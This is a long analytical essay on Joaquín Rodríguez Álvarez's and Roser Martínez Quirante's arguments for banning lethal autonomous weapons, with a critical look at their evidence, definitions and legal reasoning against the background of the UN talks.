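# Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez on lethal autonomous weapons and a ban on killer robots

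## Who Rodríguez Álvarez is and what the dispute is about

Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez is a researcher in law and technology at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). Since at least 2018 he has argued for a treaty banning weapons that can select and kill people without human control. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats at the United Nations call the ones that can kill people lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots.

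Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. Rodríguez Álvarez asks them for a preventive ban, which would prohibit the weapons before they come into wide use. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a narrower ban that keeps only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons out of use (ICRC, 2026). Under this two-tier approach, a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Several of the states that develop such weapons would prefer no new treaty.

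### From smart cities to weapons

Rodríguez Álvarez received his doctorate from the UAB in July 2015 with a thesis on technology, society and law, *La civilización ausente* ("The absent civilisation"). He studied the evaluation of health technologies and the growth of smart cities, and interviewed politicians and academics in Hamburg, Lisbon, Barcelona and Zapopan, Mexico, about how new technology affects decisions in city government. The thesis was not about weapons. He started from a form of technological determinism, the view that most social change begins with a change in technology, and he thought democracy was especially sensitive to such change. He argued that conventional risk assessment could no longer cope with the uncertainty, and proposed an "anticipatory law" that would build foresight into every level of administration and create new committees to govern technology. The publisher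 Trea released a book under the same title in 2016.

A preventive ban fits this outlook well, because if a technology reshapes institutions once it has spread, the time to legislate is before it spreads. But anyone who believes technology has so much power over society also has to explain how law could restrain it. Rodríguez Álvarez answered in the thesis that law can organise and filter information, and so supply certainties that science does not. This answer is rather abstract, and a weapons treaty is a hard test of it.

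Roser Martínez Quirante, a professor of administrative law at the UAB since 2002, was one of the thesis's three directors and later became his regular co-author on weapons. She had already published on gun regulation in the United States and Europe, according to her biography at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics to which both belong.

The journal Revista IDEES describes Rodríguez Álvarez as a researcher at the UAB's foundation and a teacher at its School of Prevention and Integral Security, with a master's degree in international relations. By the time of *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo* (2022), an article on the campaign against lethal autonomous weapons, he was a *profesor asociado* (in Spain, a part-time teaching post) in the law faculty. He was also the Spanish coordinator of Stop Killer Robots, the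 international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, he and Martínez Quirante also describe themselves as delegates to the UN weapons talks.

Rodríguez Álvarez has also worked with the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau, a peace research centre in Barcelona and a member of the coalition. He seems to have been an outside collaborator, not a member of staff, as the biographical note to the 2022 article lists no post for him there. In 2019 the centre published a report on armed and autonomous drones that he wrote with Xavier Mojal, Tica Font and Pere Brunet. Brunet, a retired professor of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, is listed as a researcher at the centre in his article *Els sistemes tecnològics a les guerres i als conflictes actuals*. He and Rodríguez Álvarez worked together on campaign projects in 2022 and signed another report in October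 2025.

Weapons are only part of his work. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists environmental law, smart cities and animal law among his fields, and he directs the *Revista de Derecho Animal*, a journal of animal law. His recent articles deal with hunger as a weapon, the energy transition and European data policy. Rodríguez Álvarez brings these interests together in the 2022 article, where he calls for a radical and absolute rejection of violence and treats violence among people, against other species and against ecosystems as always connected. He writes as an anti-militarist as well as a lawyer, but his legal arguments don't depend on his rejection of violence, so a serving officer who disagreed with it would still have to answer them.

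### One attack, from detection to firing

Suppose an army sends an armed drone to patrol a road. Before launch, someone loads a target profile, which describes in sensor data what the weapon is to attack, such as the shape of a certain vehicle. Someone also sets the area and length of the search. When the sensors detect an object in flight, software compares the readings with the profile. If they match, the drone tracks the object, the software checks any further conditions its designers wrote, and the weapon fires if they are met.

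A person can enter this sequence at several points. A pilot can watch the video, recognise the vehicle and fire. Software can find the vehicle and wait for an operator to approve the attack, or it can announce the attack and proceed unless an operator cancels in time. An autonomous weapon needs no further human action once someone has activated it. From then on, according to the article *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, the user does not know exactly which people or objects the weapon will attack, or where or when.

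The American Reaper drone is a remote-controlled weapon. A crew on the ground, who may be thousands of kilometres away, picks the target and releases the missile. A publication of the Universidad de Navarra distinguishes drones from autonomous weapons by what triggers the "critical functions" of an attack, not by how far away the crew is. A drone needs a human to act, while in an autonomous weapon algorithms trigger these functions, possibly with nobody able to stop them.

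The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is a supervised weapon. Its computers classify approaching aircraft and missiles while operators watch and can intervene. Supervision did not prevent a Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003 from mistaking a British combat aircraft for a legitimate target and killing its two crew, as Rodríguez Álvarez recounts. The system also shot down an American aircraft during the invasion and killed the pilot.

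Israel's Harpy is close to a pure case of an autonomous weapon. It is an expendable drone that circles over an area, searches for emissions from enemy radars and dives into a radar when it finds one, without an operator. The Harpy is not especially sophisticated, and its targets are machines, but under the definition used here a weapon is autonomous if no person is involved after activation. Tica Font, a founder of the Centre Delàs, defines the term differently in Xarxanet's interview *Tica Font*. She compares automatic weapons to a washing machine, which runs through fixed steps, and keeps the word "autonomous" for systems whose computers have wide discretion.

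Such choices affect how large the problem appears. Rodríguez Álvarez cites a Red Cross count of about 130 autonomous systems in 2018 and other counts near 300, but adds that these totals would include semi-autonomous weapons such as the Patriot and the Reaper. The totals therefore cannot show how many weapons already kill without a human decision.

### How much control is enough

Most governments say that a human will stay in charge, but it is unclear what they mean by this. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and the chair of ICRAC, discussed this problem in his prologue to Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez's *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018). In 2012 the US Department of Defense required "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, and in 2013 a British minister promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Sharkey objected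 that neither government had made clear what kind of supervision it had in mind. A human "in the loop" might be someone who programs the mission or presses the button that starts it.

Campaigners therefore ask for meaningful human control, which means that a person must understand, judge and be able to stop each use of force. Exactly what this requires is open to dispute, partly because an operator may have little time. CIDOB (2025), a Barcelona institute for international affairs, warns that errors will increase if an operator has twenty seconds to decide whether a target is correct. That might be enough time to see that a picture shows a truck, but it will rarely be enough to find out who is driving it. People also tend to accept what automated systems suggest, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. CIDOB adds that commanders who leave such decisions to software may gradually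 lose the capacity to take moral responsibility for them, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling".

The dispute therefore also covers some systems that fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. A system with a human approval button is outside the definition, but its operator may still have no meaningful control over it.

### The rules of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons, but its general rules still apply to them. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and never to aim at civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry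 out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

In the Xarxanet interview, Font illustrates the problem of distinction with a computer that would have to tell a shepherd with an AK-47 from a Taliban fighter planning an attack. Soldiers get this wrong too, so the example alone does not prove that machines would do worse. Her point about proportionality is more fundamental, because deciding how many bystanders' deaths a military gain can justify requires a value judgement, which better sensors do not provide. The duty to take precautions raises a more practical problem, because somebody or something has to keep checking after launch, when the operator of an autonomous weapon may no longer be involved.

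Some lawyers think the weapons could be lawful in very limited circumstances, and others expect later systems to comply in full. Sharkey replied in 2018 that both groups were talking about a technology that nobody knew how to build. Rodríguez Álvarez also allows that compliance may "perhaps" be possible in a few narrowly defined circumstances. An attack on a warship in an empty sea raises few of the problems of an attack in a city, so a total ban has to rest on more than those three rules.

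Supporters of a ban appeal to the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. It says that where no treaty applies, civilians and combatants are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Supporters argue that a machine that kills without human judgement offends against humanity and conscience even if it hits the right target. Sceptics answer that the clause helps to interpret the law but cannot outlaw a weapon by itself. Public conscience is also hard to measure. A University of Massachusetts survey of 1,000 Americans in 2013 found a majority against fully autonomous weapons, but an opinion poll does not establish a legal rule.

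### From a New York meeting to the UN in Geneva

Sharkey had raised the alarm in *The Guardian* in 2007. Two years later he founded ICRAC with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. They asked for a ban on armed autonomous unmanned systems, but for some time few people outside universities took much notice.

Seven organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to campaign together. Stop Killer Robots' *First year of campaigning* lists ICRAC, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences. Several had experience of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. The coalition went public in London on 23 April 2013, the day after a conference of 33 organisations from ten countries. The launch statement, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations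 convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), called for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on development, production and use. Besides the rules of war, the founders pointed to an accountability gap, because it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer should answer for an unlawful killing by such a weapon.

Lethal autonomous weapons reached the UN as a human rights issue. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council for a global moratorium on them, and Pakistan called for a ban during the debate. The UN's disarmament chief at the time wanted disarmament diplomats to handle the issue, as she recalls in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and lobbied governments to move it. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)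 agreed to take it up.

The CCW is a framework treaty to which states attach separate protocols. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five, on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Campaigners often cite the laser protocol because it banned a weapon in 1995, before armies had widely used it. The precedent is imperfect because a blinding laser is a particular device, while engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon.

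The larger obstacle is that the CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes only if no state party objects. Sharkey noted in 2018 that each of the convention's parties, then 121 and now 128, had a veto. The rule applies to the mandate for talks and the final report as well as to any new protocol. If one delegation opposed to a ban objects to a paragraph on the last afternoon, the others can either delete it or finish without a report. The advantage of consensus is that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, found that many CCW discussions in these years were deadlocked between humanitarian demands and what certain states saw as their military needs. Supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions had got around the same problem by negotiating outside the convention, without several major military powers.

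The states began their work on autonomous weapons with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to explore and agree on possible recommendations. Despite the group's name, any CCW party may take part and, as SIPRI explains, observer states and non-governmental organisations may attend too. The session planned for August 2017 was cancelled for lack of funds. When the group met that November, it concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. That left open which individual, if any, a court could punish for an unlawful killing.

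By 2018 Sharkey counted 26 states in favour of a ban, most recently Austria and China. China supported banning only the use of the weapons, while the campaign also wanted to ban their development, and Sharkey named China among the countries developing them. The GGE met for ten days that year and, according to *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, affirmed ten guiding principles, none of which was legally binding.

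## The 2018 book with Roser Martínez Quirante

Trea published *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* ("Artificial intelligence and lethal autonomous weapons") in September 2018. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez wrote the introduction, chapter 1 and the epilogue together. Rodríguez Álvarez alone wrote chapter 2, on technology and society, and Martínez Quirante alone wrote chapter 3, on law, which is the longest. Most of the legal argument is therefore hers, including the appeal to human dignity, but in the epilogue they both call on states to protect life and dignity from these weapons. In 2019 they published an English version, with a conclusion on armed microdrones in private hands.

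The authors also discuss Donald Trump, Brexit, Facebook and the financial crisis, and they often make large claims, such as that weapons with artificial intelligence could be a greater threat than nuclear ones. To understand what their treaty would prohibit, readers first need to know how they classify the weapons.

### Defensive, lethal and independent weapons

In chapter 1, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez use AWS (autonomous weapons systems) to mean purely defensive systems, such as missile shields. They use LAWS for systems that can identify and destroy military targets, including people, without meaningful human control. They coin a third term, lethal independent weapons systems (LIWS), for future LAWS with general artificial intelligence, which could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. They think the word "autonomous" would understate the danger of such a machine.

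An independent weapon has three traits in their account. It moves through its surroundings to places it chooses. It selects and ranks targets, chooses suitable ammunition, and fires. It also creates or changes its own goals based on what it observes and what other machines communicate to it.

The authors mention the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on warships to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it finds a target and fires, so it has the second trait. But it is not a LIWS, because the captain controls where it goes and it cannot switch from defending the ship to attacking a harbour. The authors would presumably call it a defensive AWS. Yet once a sailor has switched on the automatic mode, it is an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense, and it could kill a pilot if it fired at a crewed aircraft.

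Israel's Harpy comes closer, because it flies its own search pattern as well as selecting and attacking radars. Its users still set the search area and the kind of target, and the Harpy cannot change either. No weapon the authors describe sets its own goals. A treaty against LIWS alone would therefore cover no weapon now in service, while a treaty against LAWS would cover much more. Despite this difference, the authors sometimes write "LAWS/LIWS".

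The line between defence and attack is also not very firm. Later in chapter 1, the authors dismiss governments' talk of defensive systems as a subterfuge for building lethal ones. A better test, from the same chapter, is whether people have meaningful control while a lethal action is being set up, validated and carried out. That test does not depend on what a government says the weapon is for, or on how intelligent it is.

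### The Yemen bus and the question of what already exists

In the introduction, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez state that LAWS without meaningful human control already exist and are making terrible mistakes. Their example is the attack on a bus full of children in northern Yemen on 9 August 2018, which they attribute to the SAQR-1, a Saudi drone they call a true LAWS. They add that the United Nations considered the attack a war crime. They give no references for these claims.

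The attack is well documented. *Yemen Coalition Bus Bombing Apparent War Crime* (2018), by Human Rights Watch, reports that an airstrike by the Saudi-led coalition killed at least 26 children in or near the bus. The weapon, however, seems to have been an ordinary guided bomb. The investigative group Bellingcat examined photographs of a guidance fin and concluded in *SAA10009* (2019) that they pointed to a GBU-12 Paveway II. Business Insider reported a 500-pound laser-guided MK 82 made by Lockheed Martin, which is consistent, since a GBU-12 is an MK 82 with a guidance kit. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, quoted by Security Force Monitor, listed an "aircraft bomb".

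A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light, which an aircrew, a drone operator or soldiers on the ground normally hold on the target. Bellingcat also found that the coalition's images appeared to show the bus being targeted. The coalition at first called the strike legitimate, according to DW's *UN demands investigation into Yemen airstrike* (2018). Its assessment team later found no military justification, and the coalition promised to punish those who had made "mistakes". These findings do not establish what kind of aircraft dropped the bomb, but they include no evidence that a machine selected the bus on its own. Even if the aircraft was a drone, it could have carried a laser-guided bomb without being autonomous.

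The authors also credit the war-crime finding to the wrong body. Human Rights Watch called the attack an "apparent war crime". UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned it and asked for an independent investigation, according to UN News' *Yemen bus attack just the latest outrage against civilians*. Later that month, UN experts said that all sides in Yemen may have committed war crimes, according to Magdy (2018), in *Rights group says strike on bus in Yemen is ‘apparent war crime’*, but they were judging the war as a whole. The book came out within weeks of the bombing, which may explain the mistake, but it is still a serious one because this is the only killing that the authors blame on an autonomous weapon in their introduction.

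It also seems to conflict with chapter 1, where Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez write that all systems developed so far depend, "or should depend", on human supervision or prior human judgement in at least one critical phase, such as selecting the target or cancelling the order. They add that engineers agree nobody has yet built a totally independent system, so there is still time to legislate. One could reconcile the two passages by saying that some supervision exists but is too limited to count as meaningful control. They don't say this, however, and by adding "or should depend" they leave open whether all existing systems have such supervision.

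The claim about supervision is doubtful in any case, because nobody approves the Harpy's final dive. If programming before launch counts as prior human judgement, the Harpy meets that standard, but so does any weapon that a person has switched on. Sharkey complains about this vagueness in his prologue to the same book.

### A ban that reaches the laboratory

Rodríguez Álvarez had called for an "anticipatory law" in his thesis, and in chapter 2 he gives the historical reasons for it. He argues that new technology brings to prominence a class of people who understand it, and that rulers have to share power with them. His examples include the stirrup, which made armoured horsemen so effective that a caste of full-time knights emerged, and with it feudal society. The outcome may be more democratic or more authoritarian, but it is hard to undo. He expects artificial intelligence to have effects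 on this scale.

In their joint introduction, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez apply this outlook to weapons. They want states to ban LIWS preventively, along with "mere research" directed at building them. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which lawmakers need not wait for scientific certainty when an activity might cause grave or irreversible harm. Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, but nobody has accident statistics for weapons that do not exist. Since a first accident could be catastrophic, they conclude that the law must come first.

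But military planners can reason in the same way. They can say that a rival might build the weapon in secret and that the harm would be irreversible, so they must do the research now. Cass Sunstein, an American jurist whom the authors cite on the precautionary principle, has long objected that it gives no guidance when there are grave risks on both sides. Precaution helps the case for a ban only if states can trust one another to comply.

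Rodríguez Álvarez goes further than Martínez Quirante. In chapter 2 he rejects any weapon that uses artificial intelligence and wants related research suspended until its ethical implications are clear. He also wants courts to be able to treat research on AWS as conspiracy to commit genocide. Under the definitions in chapter 1, that would make engineers working on a missile shield suspects, which he presumably did not intend. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and a programmer who improves target recognition will seldom have that intent. In chapter 3 Martínez Quirante proposes a new, narrower offence that covers only LAWS with strong artificial intelligence that are not for defence. In the epilogue they both accept research for defensive uses, provided that people keep meaningful control.

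Their proposals for enforcement are more practical. The epilogue lists measures including treaties against research and development, further treaties to verify that nobody is experimenting, and national laws with administrative and criminal penalties. Laboratories working on artificial intelligence would have to accept inspectors and appoint compliance officers. Martínez Quirante adds protection for whistleblowers and audits that could reconstruct a project a government had split among several research centres. The authors take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model, but its inspectors look for uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and leave physical traces. Software is harder to control because anyone can copy it, and the code that lets a delivery drone avoid pedestrians may also help a weapon find them. The authors call artificial intelligence a dual-use technology and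 concede that official controls did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on diesel emissions.

Rodríguez Álvarez wants civilian companies to tell their users if personal data has helped to develop an algorithm with a military use, and to obtain explicit consent. This would not need a treaty. The duty would apply even if the finished product no longer contained the original data. He hopes this would make military contracts less attractive to technology firms.

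Rodríguez Álvarez reads the Martens clause as little more than a guide to interpretation, and puts more weight on the principle, established at Nuremberg, that individuals answer for war crimes. He argues that a person must be responsible when civilians die, and that autonomous weapons subvert that rule. Martínez Quirante agrees, but insists that the law should hold everyone in the chain responsible, from the state that paid for the weapon to the programmer and the manufacturer. If a statute can do that, the accountability gap is a reason to pass one, and is harder to use as a reason to ban the weapon.

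### The argument from dignity

Martínez Quirante's central argument in chapter 3 draws heavily on Patrick Lin, an American philosopher who writes on robot ethics. She begins by arguing that people in war have no absolute right to life but do have a right not to die arbitrarily. A killing is arbitrary unless it rests on an informed decision and human judgement, because only a human being can grasp what a life is worth and what its loss means. A machine registers people as objects, or as "bytes of information", so letting it decide on their deaths denies their dignity. She holds that this is wrong even if the machine would cause fewer deaths, because dignity ranks above life, and a state that may sometimes kill lawfully may still never treat a person as a thing.

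Martínez Quirante draws legal support from Germany, whose constitution declares human dignity inviolable. A 2005 law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner that its captors meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. Martínez Quirante explains that the law treated the passengers as part of the aircraft and their lives as numbers to be weighed, and she thinks autonomous weapons do the same to everyone they target.

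The judgment supports her argument less than she suggests. The Federal Constitutional Court objected that the state would be killing innocent passengers as a means of saving people on the ground. But it ruled that force directed only at attackers respects their dignity, because such force holds them to the consequences of their own free choices, and that force against an aircraft with nobody on board raises no problem of dignity either. The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in such an emergency, according to the press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). The judges were also considering operations outside a state of war, while most of the debate in Geneva is about war.

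Another difficulty is that the German law left the decision to a person. The defence minister would have known about the passengers on board, thought about them and decided to kill them, and the court still found that this violated their dignity. The ruling is about whom the state may sacrifice and for what purpose, and does not address whether a person or a machine must make the decision.

Older weapons also pose a problem for Martínez Quirante's argument, because conventional missiles and artillery shells do not recognise the people they hit as human beings either. Her best answer is that somebody chose the missile's target and could have chosen otherwise. This improves the argument by shifting it from what the weapon perceives to what the user knew. But a gunner who shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it, while a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a small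 area of open sea may know quite well what it will find. Unless she wants to condemn a good part of ordinary warfare, she needs to say how much the user must know about each target.

Parts of the German judgment could have helped her do so. The judges stressed that hijackers can stop the attack at any moment by giving up, and that a warning shot gives them the chance to show they are harmless. Martínez Quirante notes elsewhere in chapter 3 that soldiers may not attack an enemy who wants to surrender or is already out of the fight, and she doubts that a machine could recognise either case. Together, these points support the narrower argument that a weapon unable to recognise surrender denies its target the choice on which the court relied. That argument works against an autonomous weapon that hunts infantry, but it has little force against the Phalanx, which shoots at missiles.

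### Intuition, and Ronald Arkin's objection

Martínez Quirante also argues that people should stay in charge because they have intuition. The law assumes that officials have it when it gives them discretion, she writes, because until now all officials have been human. She draws on the psychological literature to describe intuition as fast and unconscious, based on experience and involving emotion. Machines can imitate emotions but cannot feel them, so in her view they lack the intuition the law assumes and should not be given discretion over life and death.

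Most of this description also fits a trained neural network, which reacts quickly, draws on past examples and cannot explain its outputs. The exception is feeling, but Martínez Quirante does not show that feeling makes decisions about targets more accurate or more lawful. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom she cites as an authority, warns against always trusting intuition. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint who mistakes an approaching car for a bomb is also acting on intuition.

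Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, makes this the centre of his case for military robots. Martínez Quirante quotes him through ICRAC's Rob Sparrow. Arkin argues that designers can give a robot the best sensors and let it accept higher risks than a soldier would, so it need not shoot first to protect itself. In his view, it also lacks human prejudices and the fear and anger that can drive soldiers to act immorally, and it might be better at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Others argue that robots cost less, and Martínez Quirante cites a Pentagon estimate of $850,000 a year for each soldier in Afghanistan, against $230,000 for a TALON robot.

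She accepts these advantages but answers that emotion also restrains people. Soldiers in the trenches of the First World War kept unofficial truces, and individuals have at times refused to press the button that would have started an escalation. Many soldiers are reluctant to kill at all. She also thinks governments would go to war more freely and more secretly if they no longer had to explain their own casualties to the public.

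The point about casualties is strong because it would hold even if Arkin's robots behaved perfectly. The point about compassion is less conclusive. Arkin compares how often people and machines would break the law, and a few examples of merciful soldiers or of massacres cannot settle that. Arkin could not settle it either, because he was forecasting how machines would behave before anyone had built them. The Yemen bombing, which the authors present as a robot's mistake, somewhat supports Arkin, since the evidence suggests that people aimed the bomb.

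Martínez Quirante gives two answers to Arkin. She first writes that states should ban autonomous weapons even if the machines achieved better results or came to behave like human beings. Later in the same chapter, she would allow research on machines that could take on human values, tell targets apart and make war more humane, as long as inspectors monitored it. If the later passage is her considered view, she disagrees with Arkin largely about what engineers can achieve. Rodríguez Álvarez is stricter in chapter 2, where he writes that nothing can justify handing over the power to kill, not even protecting one's own soldiers.

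## Reports and articles from 2019 to 2025

After the 2018 book, Rodríguez Álvarez wrote about autonomous weapons mostly with co-authors. The main exception is his 2022 article on the Stop Killer Robots campaign in the Spanish journal *PAPELES*. He is its only author, so it is the best guide to his own view. Much of the article is a history of the campaign, but in a few pages he explains why he wants a ban.

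### The argument of the 2022 article

Rodríguez Álvarez first argues that nobody can guarantee, now or in the foreseeable future, that autonomous weapons will comply with humanitarian law, except perhaps in a few narrow circumstances. Besides the problems with distinction and proportionality, he argues that these weapons are less predictable than others because most rely on processes that nobody can trace afterwards. It is therefore unclear how states could review whether a new autonomous weapon would be unlawful, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. An engineer can fire a hundred shells of the same type and measure where they land. If a weapon reacts to its surroundings, the engineer also has to guess which surroundings it will meet, and may miss some, such as a village on market day.

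He takes this premise almost word for word from Noel Sharkey's foreword to Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez's *Towards a New AI Race* (2019), the English version of the 2018 book. Sharkey's example of a narrow lawful use is an autonomous drone that flies to set coordinates in place of a cruise missile. The premise supports less than a full ban, because using a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law is already illegal, and a government could reply that it only needs to take its weapons reviews seriously. Supporters of a ban could answer that governments review their own weapons, usually in private, and have an interest in approving them.

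In the short ethical part of the article, Rodríguez Álvarez asks whether it is acceptable to build weapons that can kill people autonomously. He says the question touches on human dignity but does not argue for an answer. Martínez Quirante's chapter in the 2018 book contains such an argument.

Rodríguez Álvarez writes that a face-recognition system may fail to identify a woman of African descent because its training data included nobody like her, whether the engineers left such people out deliberately or without thinking. A weapon with the same gap would presumably make more mistakes about some groups than about others. He also warns of automation bias, citing the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The incidents were ten days apart, on 23 March and 2 April, not three days apart as he states.

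His explanation that the operators relied too heavily on artificial intelligence is also too simple. The Patriot classified aircraft by fixed criteria, and British military investigators of the first incident also criticised the crew's training and thought the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. Since those crews were supervising the weapon, a treaty banning only autonomous weapons would not have covered what they did.

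Of Rodríguez Álvarez's arguments, the one about escalation depends least on how well the machines perform. He points out that communications can fail at the depths where submarines operate and at the speeds of hypersonic weapons. Suppose two hostile navies each send out an autonomous submarine, and one misreads a manoeuvre as an attack and fires. The other fires back, and by the time either headquarters learns of it, the submarines are in a battle that nobody ordered. In the most optimistic case, he writes, the great powers would deter one another, but they would then fight more through proxies, at the expense of civilians. A navy could cite the same communication failures as a reason for autonomy, since a submarine that cannot reach its headquarters needs it more than most weapons do.

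He wants states to completely ban the development, research and use of autonomous weapons. The founders of the campaign had asked for an end to development, production and use, so his list adds research and omits production. He also wants to ban the use in weapons of any algorithm that is not "100%" reliable. Hardly any complex software meets that standard, and the ban, read literally, would cover many guided missiles and air-defence systems already in service.

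Rodríguez Álvarez opens the article with a war that does not involve artificial intelligence. He describes months of war drums and daily videos of tanks, aircraft and soldiers in snowy forests, and calls this a "militarist performance" that feeds the arms industry. He does not name the country, but he was evidently thinking of Ukraine, since he consulted one of his sources on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded. He complains that governments are devoting technology to war when it could help with the ecological crisis.

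He adds that the new arms race may decide present conflicts rather than future ones. Yet the only combat incidents he cites are the two from 2003, so the article gives no evidence that autonomous weapons were affecting the war in Ukraine. Tica Font of the Centre Delàs was more cautious in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, published in the winter of 2023–24. She wrote that armed forces were using the existing kinds of autonomous weapon only in very limited circumstances.

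### Why people trust machines too much

Rodríguez Álvarez had explained his distrust of these systems more fully in 2019, in chapter III of the English book, which he wrote alone. He argues against the beliefs that intelligent machines resemble people, that they are neutral and that they are reliable. To illustrate the first belief, he uses Sophia, a humanlike robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017 and appeared at the Munich Security Conference. He thinks such displays lead politicians to credit machines with understanding that the machines lack. In his view, even the phrase "machine learning" adds to the deception.

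Rodríguez Álvarez argues that machines make mistakes even more often than people. As evidence, he cites figures that Sharkey had reported from Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group. When British police used face recognition to look for criminals in crowds, an average of 95% of the matches were wrong, and 98% were wrong at London's Notting Hill Carnival.

That does not follow, because the figures describe only the alarms, not all the faces scanned. Suppose there are ten wanted people in a crowd of 100,000. The software spots nine of them, but it also raises a false alarm for one innocent person in 500. It will flag about 200 innocent people as well as the nine, so about 96% of its alarms are wrong, even though it judges more than 99% of the faces correctly.

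Rodríguez Álvarez could draw a better argument from the arithmetic than the one he makes. The odds would be the same for a weapon that searched a city for a handful of fighters, and an army cannot apologise to somebody it has killed by mistake, as the police can to somebody they have stopped. The argument is much weaker for a weapon that looks for warships in an empty sea, where most of the objects it finds may be lawful targets.

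He also discusses the Lion Air crash of 2018. Boeing had installed a system to stop the aircraft's nose from rising too high, a faulty sensor reading triggered it, and the pilots apparently could not override it. In a joint chapter of the same book, Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez describe the software as artificial intelligence, but it was a fairly simple control program. The crash therefore gives little support to his demand in chapter III to ban weapons because they use artificial intelligence. It better supports requiring that operators be able to understand a system and stop it in time.

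### Pocket drones and the right to bear arms

Martínez Quirante, the sole credited author of chapter IV of the English book, also warns about small armed drones in private hands, drawing on her earlier work on gun law. She argues that in Europe the state has a monopoly on legitimate force and could easily forbid citizens to own autonomous weapons. She thinks a ban would be harder in the United States because the Second Amendment protects a right to bear arms. She fears that Americans could claim a right to an armed drone that guards the house and decides for itself whom to shoot, and that people in other countries would then want one too.

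Shops already sell harmless pocket drones, and Martínez Quirante thinks that adding artificial intelligence and something that shoots would turn one into a lethal autonomous weapon. A joint chapter quotes an estimate that anybody could build small drones for $1,000 each. Martínez Quirante compares small drones to daggers and handguns, which can be more dangerous than swords and hunting rifles because they are easier to hide. By her count, firearms kill about 30,000 people a year in the United States, where about 300 million are in circulation. She asks readers to imagine 300 million armed drones instead, with no person pulling the trigger.

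She overstates the legal part by citing the Supreme Court's decision in *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008) as if it let citizens own any weapon they thought necessary. The court protected handguns kept at home for self-defence but accepted the tradition of banning "dangerous and unusual" weapons. She herself mentions a federal judge in Massachusetts who ruled in 2018 that the state could ban assault rifles, and recommends the same approach for drones. Her death toll also includes suicides, which make up more than half of American gun deaths and would not multiply if people bought drones to guard their homes.

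The practical worry remains despite these objections, because small drones are cheap and anyone can copy software. By 2020 Rodríguez Álvarez had expressed it too, in *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial*, an article he wrote with Martínez Quirante for Revista IDEES. They write that the UN talks concentrate on large weapons while the "true danger" is small ones in the hands of individuals. Their examples of large autonomous weapons include the Reaper, although a crew controls it remotely. In his own 2022 article, however, Rodríguez Álvarez mentions armed groups and other non-state users only in a parenthesis, so small drones seem to be mainly Martínez Quirante's concern.

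A treaty would bind governments, so it could only indirectly stop a private individual from making an autonomous weapon with a hobby drone and a downloaded program. It would have to oblige each state to make private possession a crime, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons. Even then, the parts have ordinary uses, so police would face the same problem that inspectors would have with laboratories.

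### What the treaty would cover

Rodríguez Álvarez has not always proposed the same scope for the ban. The 2019 Centre Delàs report he wrote with Mojal, Font and Brunet, whose title means "New weapons against ethics and people", covers armed drones as well as autonomous ones. In chapter III of the English book, he repeats his 2018 demand to rule out every weapon that uses artificial intelligence. Two years later, in *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez write that weapons under remote human control are not in question in the current debate.

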